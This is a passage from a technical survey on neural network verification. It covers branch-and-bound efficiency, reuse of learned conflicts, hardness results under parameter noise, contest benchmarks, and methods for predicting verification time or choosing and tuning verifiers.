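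| Rule | ACAS Xu safety: time-outs | Mean time | ACAS Xu robustness: time-outs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 23 | 693 s | 122 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 27 | 771 s | 144 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 25 | 776 s | 176 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 63 | 1,347 s | 563 | 750 s |

The 56% reduction mentioned earlier is measured against Pseudo-Impact, by far the weakest rule. Compared with the best existing rule, the reduction was 10% on the safety rules and 6% on robustness. On the safety rules, the learned rule saves about 79 seconds per instance, so the time saved makes up for the training time after roughly 90 instances.

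All four versions used Pseudo-Impact for the first three levels of splits, so the test doesn't compare them on the earliest choices, which can do the most damage. It also covers only ACAS Xu networks, so it doesn't show whether the learned rule would work on an image classifier.

### Bounding thousands of cases at once

A graphics processor is fast when it applies the same operation to many lists of numbers at once. Bound propagation suits it well because every case in the tree uses the same weight matrices and differs only in its limits and fixed phases. The verifier can stack thousands of cases and send them through the network together, since none of them depends on another's result. VeriStable processed up to 4,000 at a time.

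General-purpose linear programming is harder to speed up this way because each linear program takes its own sequence of steps to solve. According to Zhang and colleagues, verifiers based on bound propagation can be 100 to 1,000 times faster than a general-purpose solver, especially on large networks.

BICCOS uses the same list of learned cuts for all cases and accounts for each case's fixed phases inside the bound formula, because rewriting every cut for each case would be slow.

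A thousandfold speed-up lets a solver search about ten more levels of a full tree in the same time, because ten levels of two-way splits produce 1,024 cases. It can cut an hour to a few seconds, but it makes little difference if the tree needs a hundred more levels.

### Starting from an earlier instance

Engineers often verify many similar instances, such as when they try one radius after another to find the largest safe radius around an image. Some answers carry over without any computation, because a specification that holds for one radius also holds for every smaller one, and a counterexample remains a counterexample when the radius grows. For the other instances, the verifier can try to reuse parts of the earlier search.

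*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) saves conflicts, which are combinations of phases that no counterexample in the searched region has, and reuses them in later searches. If the network is the same, a conflict found for one region also holds for any smaller region inside it, because every counterexample in the smaller region is also in the larger one. It may not hold if the region grows. In a search for the safe radius, each run can therefore use the conflicts from all earlier runs with a larger radius.

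Adding conflict reuse to Marabou sped up a search for the safe radius of 1,000 handwritten digits. The mean time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. The gain was larger in a spacecraft-docking test, where the mean time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. In that test, Marabou halved the input region whenever it ran out of time and passed its conflicts on to both halves. In a third test, which looked for the pixels that determine a traffic-sign classifier's answer, only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse, and the final results barely improved.

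In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) use SYMPHONY, a general-purpose solver that can start from the search tree and cuts of an earlier search. When only the radius changes, the solver can convert the bound for each old case into a bound for the new instance. When the image or the network changes, it can keep the shape of the tree, but it needs to check or recompute the old bounds and cuts because they may be wrong.

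The table gives mean times for the second instance of each pair, with a limit of one hour. The first three rows are for the middle of three digit classifiers, and the last row compares different classifiers on the same image and radius.

| What changed | Answers | Pairs | From scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | both hold | 648 | 730 s | 83 s |
| Radius | both violated | 120 | 142 s | 731 s |
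| Image | any | 113 | 1,635 s | 295 s |
| Network | any | 133 | 978 s | 350 s |

Starting from another radius also settled 191 of the 474 instances that had timed out. But when both specifications were violated, the warm start was slower in 116 of 120 pairs. These instances were fairly quick to begin with, and SYMPHONY has no attack for finding counterexamples. When the network changed, 54 instances were faster and 43 were slower, and most of the average gain came from instances that had previously timed out.

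These speed-ups probably overstate what a leading verifier would gain. Bosman and colleagues point out that SYMPHONY is not a state-of-the-art baseline. It also starts without the tight bounds that modern verifiers compute in seconds. Elsaleh and colleagues used the same middle classifier with a dedicated verifier, and their search for the safe radius became only 1.35 times as fast. The two tests measure different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

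### Verifying a network in parts

A verifier could also divide the network in two. It would first prove a statement about the outputs of a middle layer, then prove that the remaining layers meet the specification whenever that statement is true. If each part has 20 unstable neurons, the two searches have at most about two million leaves in total, compared with a trillion for the whole network. If a developer later retrains only the layers in the second part, the first proof remains valid.

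The difficulty is finding the right statement. In the network with a, b and c, the simplest statement, that a and b each lie between 0 and 2, allows a + b = 4, so it is too weak to prove that y stays below 2.2. The statement "a + b is at most 2" would be enough, but finding and proving it is most of the original problem. In a wide layer, a useful statement may have to describe how hundreds of neurons depend on one another.

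### When reuse isn't enough

All these methods need settled cases to have something in common. If every conflict involves all the neurons on its path, the conflicts can't be shortened and offer little to reuse. Short conflicts don't guarantee a short search either. In the one-hidden-layer network built from a 3-SAT formula, each clause yields a conflict of three phases, the ones that make all its literals false. The verifier can start with all these conflicts, but finding an activation pattern that avoids them is still the original 3-SAT problem. So unless P = NP, no method of storing and reusing conflicts can make every such search fast.

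## Are hard instances rare accidents?

Complexity theorists choose every coefficient of a 3-SAT network by hand, but the weights of a trained network are partly random, because training starts from random values and uses the examples in random order. One might therefore suspect that hard instances depend on exact coefficients and would become easy if each coefficient were changed slightly at random.

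Some hard instances do become easy after a small change to the network. In the three-neuron example, "y is at least 1" holds with a margin of zero, so a verifier that only cuts boxes never finishes. If the constant in the output rises by 0.001, the verifier finishes once the box in the corner has sides of 0.002. If the constant falls by 0.001, the corner is a counterexample.

The repaired version of the original NP-hardness reduction is just as fragile. It has a unit for each variable that computes |x − ½| − ½, and an input can be a counterexample only if every unit outputs exactly 0. If noise changes the constant in one unit from −0.5 to −0.5001, that unit's output is always negative, and no counterexample exists. With 100 variables, the chance that noise lowers none of the 100 constants is 2^−100. The noisy specification therefore almost certainly holds, whatever the formula, and a verifier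 can prove it by checking a single unit.

Unstable neurons are less fragile. The ones that Relusplitter adds can have input ranges such as −1.5 to 2.5, so shifting a bias by 0.001 doesn't make them stable.

### Smoothed analysis

Spielman and Teng introduced smoothed analysis in the early 2000s to deal with this kind of question. An adversary picks the worst instance it can find, and random noise of typical size σ then changes every number in it slightly. The smoothed running time is the average time over the noise, for the worst choice the adversary could make:

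smoothed time = max over base instances I of (average over the noise of the time on I + noise).

An algorithm is fast in this sense if its smoothed time is at most a polynomial in the size of the instance and 1/σ. An isolated hard instance usually adds little to the smoothed time, because the noise almost always moves the adversary's choice to an easier neighbour. If most of the neighbours are hard too, the average time stays high.

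The best-known success concerns the simplex method, which solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner of the region that the inequalities allow. It usually needs few steps in practice, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed a distorted cube on which a standard version visits all 2^n corners, where n is the number of variables. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed time. A linear program whose data contain some random error is therefore very unlikely to be anything like the distorted cube.

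Linear programs also have other methods that are fast even in the worst case, whereas verification is NP-hard. But NP-hardness doesn't rule out a similar result. The knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays below a weight limit, is also NP-hard. Its hard instances depend on the exact digits of the numbers, and a simple method solves it in polynomial time on average when the numbers contain noise.

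Noise can make neural network problems easier too. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021) considers how to recover an unknown network with one hidden layer from examples of its inputs and outputs. If random noise has changed the first layer's weights, recovery takes polynomial time, as long as the network doesn't have too many neurons for its number of inputs. The noise helps by making the neurons' weights sufficiently different from one another.

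### A network whose answer survives noise

In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) constructs networks that encode 3-SAT formulas so robustly that random noise in the parameters almost never changes the answer.

The network has one hidden layer, with four ReLU neurons for each clause. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the values of the clause's literals, so q = x for a variable and q = 1 − x for a negated one. The clause contributes

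⅔ [ReLU(q₁ − ½) + ReLU(q₂ − ½) + ReLU(q₃ − ½)] − ReLU((q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − ⅓).

The first three neurons reward true literals, and the fourth takes back the excess if more than one is true. For the clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) this gives:

| Input | Reward | Taken back | Clause output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| (1, 1, 0) | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |
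| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | ⅙ | −⅙ |

A true clause adds ⅓ and a false one adds nothing. The last row shows that the counterexample to the original reduction now gets a low output, so the network needs no separate unit to force the inputs to 0 or 1.

Other inputs between 0 and 1 don't help either, by the same kind of rounding argument as for the earlier 3-SAT network. Let δᵢ again be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Compared with the ideal output of ⅓ per clause, the original input loses ⅓ of δᵢ each time xᵢ appears in the formula. It also loses ⅓ for each clause that is false after rounding, and it can win back at most ⅓ of the δᵢ in those false clauses. What it wins back is never more than what it lost through the δᵢ, so rounding never lowers the output. If the formula has m clauses and every assignment makes at least u of them false, the largest output over the whole box is therefore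 exactly

(m − u)/3.

If u could be as small as 1, the outputs in the two cases would differ by only ⅓, and noise in thousands of coefficients could easily hide that difference. Soltanalian avoids this problem with a theorem Håstad published in 2001. It is NP-hard to tell whether a formula has a solution, even if one knows that otherwise every assignment makes at least 10% of its clauses false.

With 600 clauses, the largest output is 200 if the formula has a solution and at most 180 if every assignment makes 10% of the clauses false. The specification requires the output to be at most 190, which leaves a margin of 10 on either side. For m clauses, the threshold is 19m/60 and the margin is m/60, so the margin grows in proportion to the number of clauses.

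### How much the noise can move the output

Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, then rounds the results to a fixed number of binary digits. The original weights and biases lie between −1 and 1. The noise is about as large as the largest rounding error for a number just above 1 in the common 16-bit floating-point format.

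The proof bounds how much changing each coefficient can change the output anywhere in the box. For example, changing a hidden neuron's bias by 0.001 changes the output by at most 0.002, because the noisy output weights never exceed 2 in size. Per unit of change, the bounds for all coefficients add up to at most 23m. The average size of Gaussian noise is about 0.8 standard deviations, and the standard deviation here is 2^−11, so the total bound averages at most 23m × 0.8 × 2^−11, or about m/110. This is a little over half the margin of m/60.

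For 600 clauses, this allows an average movement of about 5.4, while the margin is 10. The total movement is the sum of thousands of independent changes, so it is rarely far from its average. Soltanalian shows that the noise leaves the correct answer unchanged with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8), where m is the number of clauses. The chance of a changed answer is below 0.04% with 64 clauses and below 10^−32 with 600.

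The noise can probably be much larger in practice. Soltanalian tested small formulas with eight clauses on three variables, for which a program can compute the exact largest output after noise. With 86 times as much noise as in the theorem, the answer survived in about 70% of cases. Soltanalian then combined many such formulas that share no variables, so their outputs add up. With 128 of them, the answer survived in about 99% of cases, because the random errors partly cancelled while the margins added up. With 129 times the theorem's noise, adding more formulas no longer made the answers almost completely reliable, because the noise consistently shifted the outputs in one direction.

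### What follows for verifiers

Suppose a complete verifier had a polynomial average running time under this noise, for every base network. One could then use it to solve 3-SAT:

1. Translate the formula into one of Håstad's two kinds and build the network.
2. Add random noise to the weights and biases.
3. Run the verifier for up to 100 times its average running time.
4. Answer "solvable" if it reports a violation and "not solvable" otherwise.

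The verifier runs out of time in at most 1% of the runs, and the noise changes the answer in fewer than 0.04%. A computer can only approximate Gaussian noise, which adds at most another 1% to the error rate. So the procedure is right almost 98% of the time on every formula, and repeating it reduces the error further.

That would place NP inside BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists doubt this almost as strongly as they doubt that P = NP. If they are right, no complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every base network.

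The earlier 3-SAT network with one hidden layer would give a weaker result than Soltanalian's. The gap between its two cases is always 1, so the noise must shrink as the network grows to leave the answer unchanged. This would still rule out a running time polynomial in the network's size and 1/σ, because 1/σ would grow only polynomially with the network's size. But it would leave open whether noise of some fixed size, such as 0.0005, makes every large network easy, a possibility that Soltanalian's result rules out.

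Soltanalian notes that the convex maximum-cut network mentioned earlier gives a similar result, so the argument doesn't depend on 3-SAT either. Håstad also proved that approximating a maximum cut beyond a certain accuracy is NP-hard, and the relevant gap again grows in proportion to the network's size.

### Why the result says little about trained networks

The adversary still chooses the base network. Noise can turn one hard network into a whole neighbourhood of hard networks, but the result doesn't establish how often training ends up in such a neighbourhood. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The result is also compatible with fast verification when few neurons are unstable, few inputs vary, or training has produced favourable margins.

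The noise affects only existing connections, and each hidden neuron has at most three inputs. If the noise added a small weight from every input to every neuron, the bound on its total effect would grow with the number of inputs. The same proof would then work only for noise that shrinks as the network grows, not for a fixed noise level.

The result comes from a single-author technical report of July 2026, and Soltanalian acknowledges using language models substantially to explore the proof and draft the text. The construction is simple enough to check by hand, as in the table above, and the rest of the proof relies mainly on a standard theorem about approximation and a standard inequality about Gaussian noise. Soltanalian also tested the formula for the largest output on 18 random 3-SAT instances, and its values matched a general-purpose solver's results up to rounding error. These checks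 make a simple mistake less likely, but the full argument needs independent review.

### A large margin isn't enough

The new networks also fill a gap in the argument about continuity. The hard networks in that argument had a small margin compared with their Lipschitz constant, which left open the possibility that a margin in proportion to the constant would make verification easy.

In the maximum norm, each clause of the new network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if its three variables are different. When the fourth neuron is active, the slopes in the three variables are each ⅓ or −⅓. When it is inactive, at most one literal can be above ½, so at most one slope is non-zero, and its size is ⅔. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is therefore at most m, before the noise. Since the margin is m/60, the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant is at least 1/60, however large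 the formula is.

Even with this favourable ratio, the covering formula gives 30^n evaluations for n variables. With 100 variables this is about 10^148, far more than the 10^30 possible assignments.

The margin is also large compared with the outputs. The output is −m/6 when every input is ½ and never exceeds m/3, so the margin is at least a thirtieth of the full range.

As with the earlier 3-SAT network, every neuron is unstable and the first relaxed bound is the same for every formula, solvable or not. Here that bound is m/3, above the threshold of 19m/60. Each clause that the verifier makes false by splitting lowers the bound by at least ⅓, so the verifier can always drop a case once more than a twentieth of the clauses are false.

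These instances are hard partly because each input ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the formula has no solution, and a robustness specification lets each input change by only 2/255 around a given point. The output at that point is at least m/60 below the threshold, and a change of 2/255 can raise it by at most about m/128. Evaluating the network once at that point therefore proves the specification, even with thousands of inputs.

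### A hundred formulas that verifiers can solve

The verification contest includes a benchmark called SAT ReLU, whose networks are the kind complexity theorists use to prove hardness. Its proposer, Edoardo Manino, generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable. Half of them have a solution. Manino turned each formula into a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second is above zero unless every input is exactly 0 or 1.

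The purpose was to find bugs, since the correct answer to each instance is known in advance. Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per instance:

| Verifier | Proofs, out of 50 | Counterexamples, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | 50 each | 50 each |
| CORA | 50 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 |
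| nnenum | 3 | 28 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 |
| NNV, n2v | 0 each | 50 each |

Four programs solved every instance, and they can't have done so by trying every assignment. NNV and n2v found every counterexample but completed no proofs, so the proofs weren't easy for every method.

SuperSimple's 31 proofs are weak evidence that linear bounds were enough, because all 14 of its answers that the judges rejected in the main track came from this benchmark. Rounding may have contributed. If the network uses units like those in the repaired reduction, the relaxed second output can reach exactly 0, and a tiny rounding error then determines whether the verifier reports the specification as proven.

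The satisfiable half contains some very easy formulas. A random assignment makes each clause false with probability ⅛, so with 100 variables and 100 clauses, about one random assignment in 630,000 satisfies the whole formula. An attack guided by the network's slopes should need far fewer attempts. With more clauses per variable, solutions become rarer and harder to find.

The ratio of clauses to variables doesn't explain the proofs as well. Large random 3-SAT formulas change from almost always solvable to almost never solvable at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and formulas near this point are the hardest of their size for logic solvers. With at most five clauses per variable, the larger unsolvable formulas in the benchmark are probably near that point. But 100 variables is few for this kind of problem. A modern logic solver usually takes well under a second on such a formula, and many of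 the benchmark's formulas are smaller.

A verifier could also recognise the encoding, recover the formula and pass it to a logic solver. None of the developers mention this in their descriptions in the contest report. SobolBox, which mainly searches for counterexamples, has a special mode for binary inputs that can't prove that a specification holds. NeuralSAT settled all 100 instances, and its developers state that it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks. It uses conflict learning, a technique from logic solvers that may suit these networks even if the program doesn't recognise the encoding. The other programs may still treat these networks specially in ways their developers didn't describe.

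Several verifiers settle all of the SAT ReLU networks, even though these networks depend on exact coefficients, and a small positive error in the second output would make them reject every input. Soltanalian's networks form a provably hard family without depending on exact coefficients, but the small ones are still easy. A general-purpose solver found the exact maximum of each of the 18 networks in the comparison above, which had between 72 and 188 neurons. This is consistent with the hardness theorem, which describes how the time grows with size.

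### What logic solvers suggest

A similar puzzle arises with logic solvers. They can often solve formulas from hardware and software design with hundreds of thousands of variables, but can fail on random formulas with only a thousand. Size therefore explains little of the difficulty, and researchers have instead looked for structure in the industrial formulas.

One explanation is that such a formula may have a small "backdoor", a set of variables whose values, once fixed, leave a problem that a fast method can finish. Another is that the variables form groups, with many clauses inside each group and few between groups, as one would expect from a circuit built from separate parts. The solver can then learn short conflicts within one group and reuse them often. However, finding a small backdoor can be hard, and researchers have constructed formulas that are difficult despite having clear groups.

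A network's unstable neurons are a backdoor in this sense, because fixing their phases leaves a linear program. A much smaller set may be enough. In Reluplex, for example, splitting on a tenth of the neurons settled the rest. The idea of separate groups applies less easily to neural networks, because each neuron in a fully connected layer receives every output of the previous layer.

No explanation for trained networks seems to be as well tested. The five measures of Troxell and colleagues come close, but their tests used mostly constructed instances. A stronger test would measure a structural feature in many trained networks, hold network size and the number of unstable neurons fixed, and check whether removing the feature slows verification.

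## Can verification time be predicted before the solver runs?

Running time may be predictable even though nobody can fully explain why some trained networks are hard to verify. A statistical model could learn from past runs which kinds of instance tend to be slow. An engineer could then skip instances predicted to time out, or pick the verifier most likely to finish.

The model needs features, which are numbers that describe an instance and take far less time to compute than verification does. One bounding pass gives the number of unstable neurons and a lower bound on the minimum output, and a quick attack gives an upper bound on that minimum. The specification gives the radius and the number of inputs that vary. Suppose the output must stay above 0. If the bounds on its minimum are −0.1 and 3, a few splits will probably be enough, but if they are −40 and 0.2, the search could be very long.

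### Why small differences matter so much

Verification time is hard to predict partly because a small change in how often the bounds succeed can greatly change the size of the search, as a simple model of branch and bound shows. Suppose the bounds fail on the whole instance and then settle each new case with the same probability p. Each unsettled case is split into two new ones, of which 2(1 − p) stay unsettled on average. With p = 0.6, this average is 0.8, and the search ends after 11 cases on average. With p = 0.51, it takes 101 cases on average. With p = 0.4, the average number of unsettled cases grows by 20% per level and reaches about 9,000 after 50 levels.

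In a real search p changes from level to level, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest why many runs either finish quickly or don't finish at all. Two instances with p = 0.51 and p = 0.49 could look the same before the search yet take very different amounts of time.

A verifier can estimate such a probability by sampling. *FocusBranch* (2026) does this for specifications that let an attacker change a few pixels. Before the main search, its planner computes bounds for a sample of cases of each size and records how often the bounds succeed and how long they take. It then chooses the search plan with the lowest estimated total time. The sample comes from the instance itself, so the planner doesn't need data from other networks.

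### Stopping runs that will time out

Once the search is running, the verifier can track how quickly the bounds improve and whether the number of open cases is growing. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) use this information to decide whether to continue a run. They tested three branch-and-bound verifiers, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, on up to 11 image benchmarks, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance.

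Every ten seconds, a classifier predicts whether the verifier will finish within the time limit. The classifier is a random forest of 200 decision trees. Some of its features stay fixed during the search, such as the initial bounds, the result of the attack and the number of unstable neurons. Others change, including the current bounds, the depth of the search tree, the number of cases and the share of them already settled. If the classifier is at least 99% confident of a timeout, the run stops and returns "unknown", so a wrong prediction can't produce a false result, though it can stop a run that would have finished in time.

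On average, the classifier caught 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable instances that were still running after ten seconds. Kaulen and colleagues report an average saving of 64% in running time. Adding up their results for α,β-CROWN over all 11 benchmarks shows how the saving depends on the confidence required:

| Confidence required to stop | GPU hours | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
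| never stop early | 326 | 5,785 |
| 99% | 71 | 5,768 |
| 90% | 49 | 5,744 |
| 50% | 35 | 5,625 |

At 99%, α,β-CROWN lost only 17 answers. Ten of those came from a benchmark where just one of 980 instances had timed out, so the classifier had almost no timeouts to learn from.

A shorter fixed time limit would achieve part of the saving without any prediction. On a benchmark of 500 instances for a single CIFAR-10 network, each verifier solved only 11 to 15 instances after the first ten seconds. A ten-second limit would have lost them and used at most 1.4 GPU hours. With early stopping, α,β-CROWN used 2.5 GPU hours instead of 52 and lost one answer. The published savings are measured against the full 600-second limit, so they don't show how much better the classifier is than a well-chosen shorter limit.

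The features describing the search tree were the most useful overall. The initial bounds and the attack mattered mainly at the early checks. The number of unstable neurons had little influence. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, within which the verifiers never came near the maximum depth of the tree. Another possible reason is that each classifier used data from only one network, and the number of unstable neurons probably varies less between images than between networks.

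Predicting the actual running time was harder. Kaulen and colleagues fitted a second model to predict it once, ten seconds into each run, and measured how well the predictions ranked the instances from fast to slow. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relationship. For α,β-CROWN, the correlation was 0.95 and 0.93 on two fully connected digit classifiers, between 0.59 and 0.76 on most other benchmarks, and −0.37 on one where almost all instances had finished before the prediction. They concluded that the predictions weren't yet good enough for practical use.

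Even this model makes its prediction only after the solver has started, because some of its features come from the search itself. The solver can settle many instances within ten seconds.

### No verifier is best on every instance

Predictions could also help an engineer choose a verifier. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) includes his and his colleagues' 2024 comparison of eight complete verifiers. They ran the verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images per network and pixel changes of up to 0.012. The table covers the ReLU networks without max-pooling layers.

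| Verifiers | Images | Instances | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five that run on CPUs | MNIST | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| five that run on CPUs | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| three that run on GPUs | MNIST | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| three that run on GPUs | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

A single weak program could make the last column small, so the table alone doesn't prove that the verifiers complement each other. König and his colleagues therefore also counted the instances that each verifier solved and none of the others did. They found that the top verifiers have different strengths and that none is consistently best. The same was true in the 2022 contest, where nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances on fully connected networks that the other didn't. Some of the programs would probably have done better with tuned settings than with the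 defaults.

### Configuring a solver

Different settings of one program can complement each other too. MIPVerify and Venus, another verifier based on mixed-integer programming, both use the commercial solver Gurobi. König tuned 62 of Gurobi's settings. One configuration was 500 times as fast as the default on one instance but timed out on another that the default could solve. No single configuration significantly reduced the mean time.

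König therefore built portfolios of up to four configurations that run in parallel until one finishes. A tuning program called Hydra adds the configurations one at a time. Hydra scores a candidate by the candidate's own time on instances where it is faster than the existing portfolio, and by the portfolio's time on all others, so it can add a candidate that is very fast on a few instances even if it is slow on the rest. Tuning each portfolio took 192 hours, plus validation time.

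The next table compares the portfolios with the default settings at equal total CPU time. The 500-neuron network is the slowest of the five digit classifiers in the comparison by Tjeng and colleagues, and mnistnet is a digit classifier with two hidden layers. The last two columns count each timeout as ten times the time limit and exclude instances that no tested setup solved.

| Verifier | Network | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, portfolio | Penalised mean, default | Penalised mean, portfolio |
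|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 500 neurons | 17.7% | 15.0% | 20,117 s | 8,478 s |
| MIPVerify | mnistnet | 1.6% | 1.4% | 2,969 s | 1,844 s |
| Venus | 500 neurons | 9.8% | 6.1% | 6,534 s | 636 s |
| Venus | mnistnet | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1,975 s | 272 s |
| Venus | ACAS Xu | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1,314 s | 443 s |

For the first row, König reports a 4.7-fold speed-up over the default solver running on 32 cores, which used CPU time less efficiently than it did on one core. The speed-up over the default on one core, the baseline used in the table, is 2.4-fold.

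### Choosing one configuration per instance

Running four configurations in parallel wastes the work of the three that don't finish first. In the master's thesis *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, Kareem (2023) tried to avoid this by predicting which of König's four configurations for the 500-neuron network would be best for each image. Kareem based the predictions on hundreds of general features of mixed-integer programs, such as their size and the solver's first bounds.

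Selecting a configuration for each image didn't work. The most accurate version picked the fastest configuration for 32% of the images, slightly below the 33% it would have achieved by always picking the same one. In one typical test, the selector solved eight images that the best single configuration didn't, but failed on 23 that the single configuration solved. When Kareem gave the selection software the true running times as features, it achieved 99% of the possible improvement, so the software itself wasn't at fault.

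A model using Kareem's features did predict whether a specification holds, with 98% accuracy among runs that finished. But on the 500-neuron network, always guessing "holds" would have been right for 89% of the finished runs. The test also excludes runs that timed out, for which a prediction would be most useful.

Selection has worked better for ordinary software. In *Algorithm Selection for Software Verification using Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a program that picks a verifier for each problem solved 9.3% more problems than the best single verifier, even counting the time needed to choose. According to *CHCVerif* (2025), about a third of the entries in the 2025 software verification contest chose between algorithms or combined several. Kareem's failure may therefore be due to the features rather than to selection itself. Kaulen and colleagues use features that describe a verifier's own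 bounds and search tree, and they hope to try these features for selection.

### What to do with runs that hit the limit

A timeout shows only that a run would have taken longer than the limit. Suppose six of ten instances finish in 2 seconds each and four reach a limit of 600 seconds. Counting the timeouts as 600 seconds gives a mean of 241 seconds, which is far from the time of any run. Leaving them out gives a mean of 2 seconds, which doesn't reflect the four failures. If the limit were 1,200 seconds and the same four runs failed, the first mean would nearly double to 481 seconds even though the verifier was no slower.

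Counting each timeout as ten times the limit penalizes failures heavily, but the factor of ten is arbitrary. In the Venus test on the 500-neuron network, the default settings timed out on 379 images that the portfolio solved. Those timeouts account for about 5,800 seconds of the default's 6,534-second mean. If each timeout counted as the limit, the portfolio's advantage would shrink from 10-fold to about 3-fold. The true ratio is unknown because nobody knows how long the unfinished runs would have taken.

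It is safer to report the share of instances solved by each point in time. *PEREGRiNN* (2020) does this for several verifiers on 300 instances. Neurify proved by far the most instances under very short time limits but never more than 150, so the best choice of verifier depended on the limit. The median is also reliable if more than half of the runs finish. The verification contest gives no extra points for speed within the time limit, as Ladner and colleagues explain, so its scores can't be used to compare running times.

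A model that predicts running times must also account for runs that timed out. Training it only on finished runs makes its predictions too short, while treating each timeout as a run of exactly 600 seconds leaves it unable to distinguish an instance that needs 11 minutes from one that needs a year. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end, avoids both errors by recording a timeout as "more than 600 seconds". Kaulen and colleagues' early-stopping classifier doesn't need the missing times, because it predicts only whether a run will finish within the limit.

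Researchers also have to separate timeouts from other failures. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested verifiers that check a network's code, with a time limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive runs ended near the limit, but almost a third ended within seconds because many verifiers rejected the input. Recording a rejection as "more than 900 seconds" would wrongly suggest that the instance is hard.

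### Would a fitted model work on another network?

Kaulen and colleagues' benchmarks include fully connected and convolutional networks and a transformer, with ordinary, adversarial and certified training. Early stopping saved time on nearly all of them, so the method works for many kinds of network. But the researchers fitted a new set of classifiers for each benchmark and verifier, and each benchmark had only one network. They therefore tested each classifier only on new images, with the same network as in its training data.

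Collecting the training data takes a lot of time too, because the verifier runs that supply it have to continue to the full time limit. For a test set of 10,000 images, an engineer might run the verifier in full on 800 and use early stopping on the rest. If the saving for α,β-CROWN carried over, the total would be about 28% of the original time. For a network with only a few specifications, fitting a classifier this way would take more time than it saved.

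A classifier trained on one network may fail on another because the same feature value can mean different things. For example, a lower bound of −2 is close to the threshold if the network's scores range over hundreds, but far from it if they range from −3 to 3. The radius and the number of inputs are constant in most of these benchmarks, so the classifiers couldn't learn how either affects the time. The time needed to bound a batch of cases also depends on the graphics processor.

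König's tuned settings for ACAS Xu are limited evidence that what is learned from some networks can carry over to others. Tuning and validation used only 20 instances, so at least 25 of the 45 networks were not used in either, yet the portfolio's penalised mean time on the test instances was about a third as long. However, all 45 networks have the same architecture and do closely related tasks, and the experiment tested solver settings rather than predictions of verification time.

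A proper test would fit a model to ten of the benchmarks and predict verification times on the eleventh, then repeat this with whole architectures and training methods left out. None of these studies reports such a test. They also don't test whether a model fitted at one radius works at another, or whether it stays accurate after the verifier is updated.
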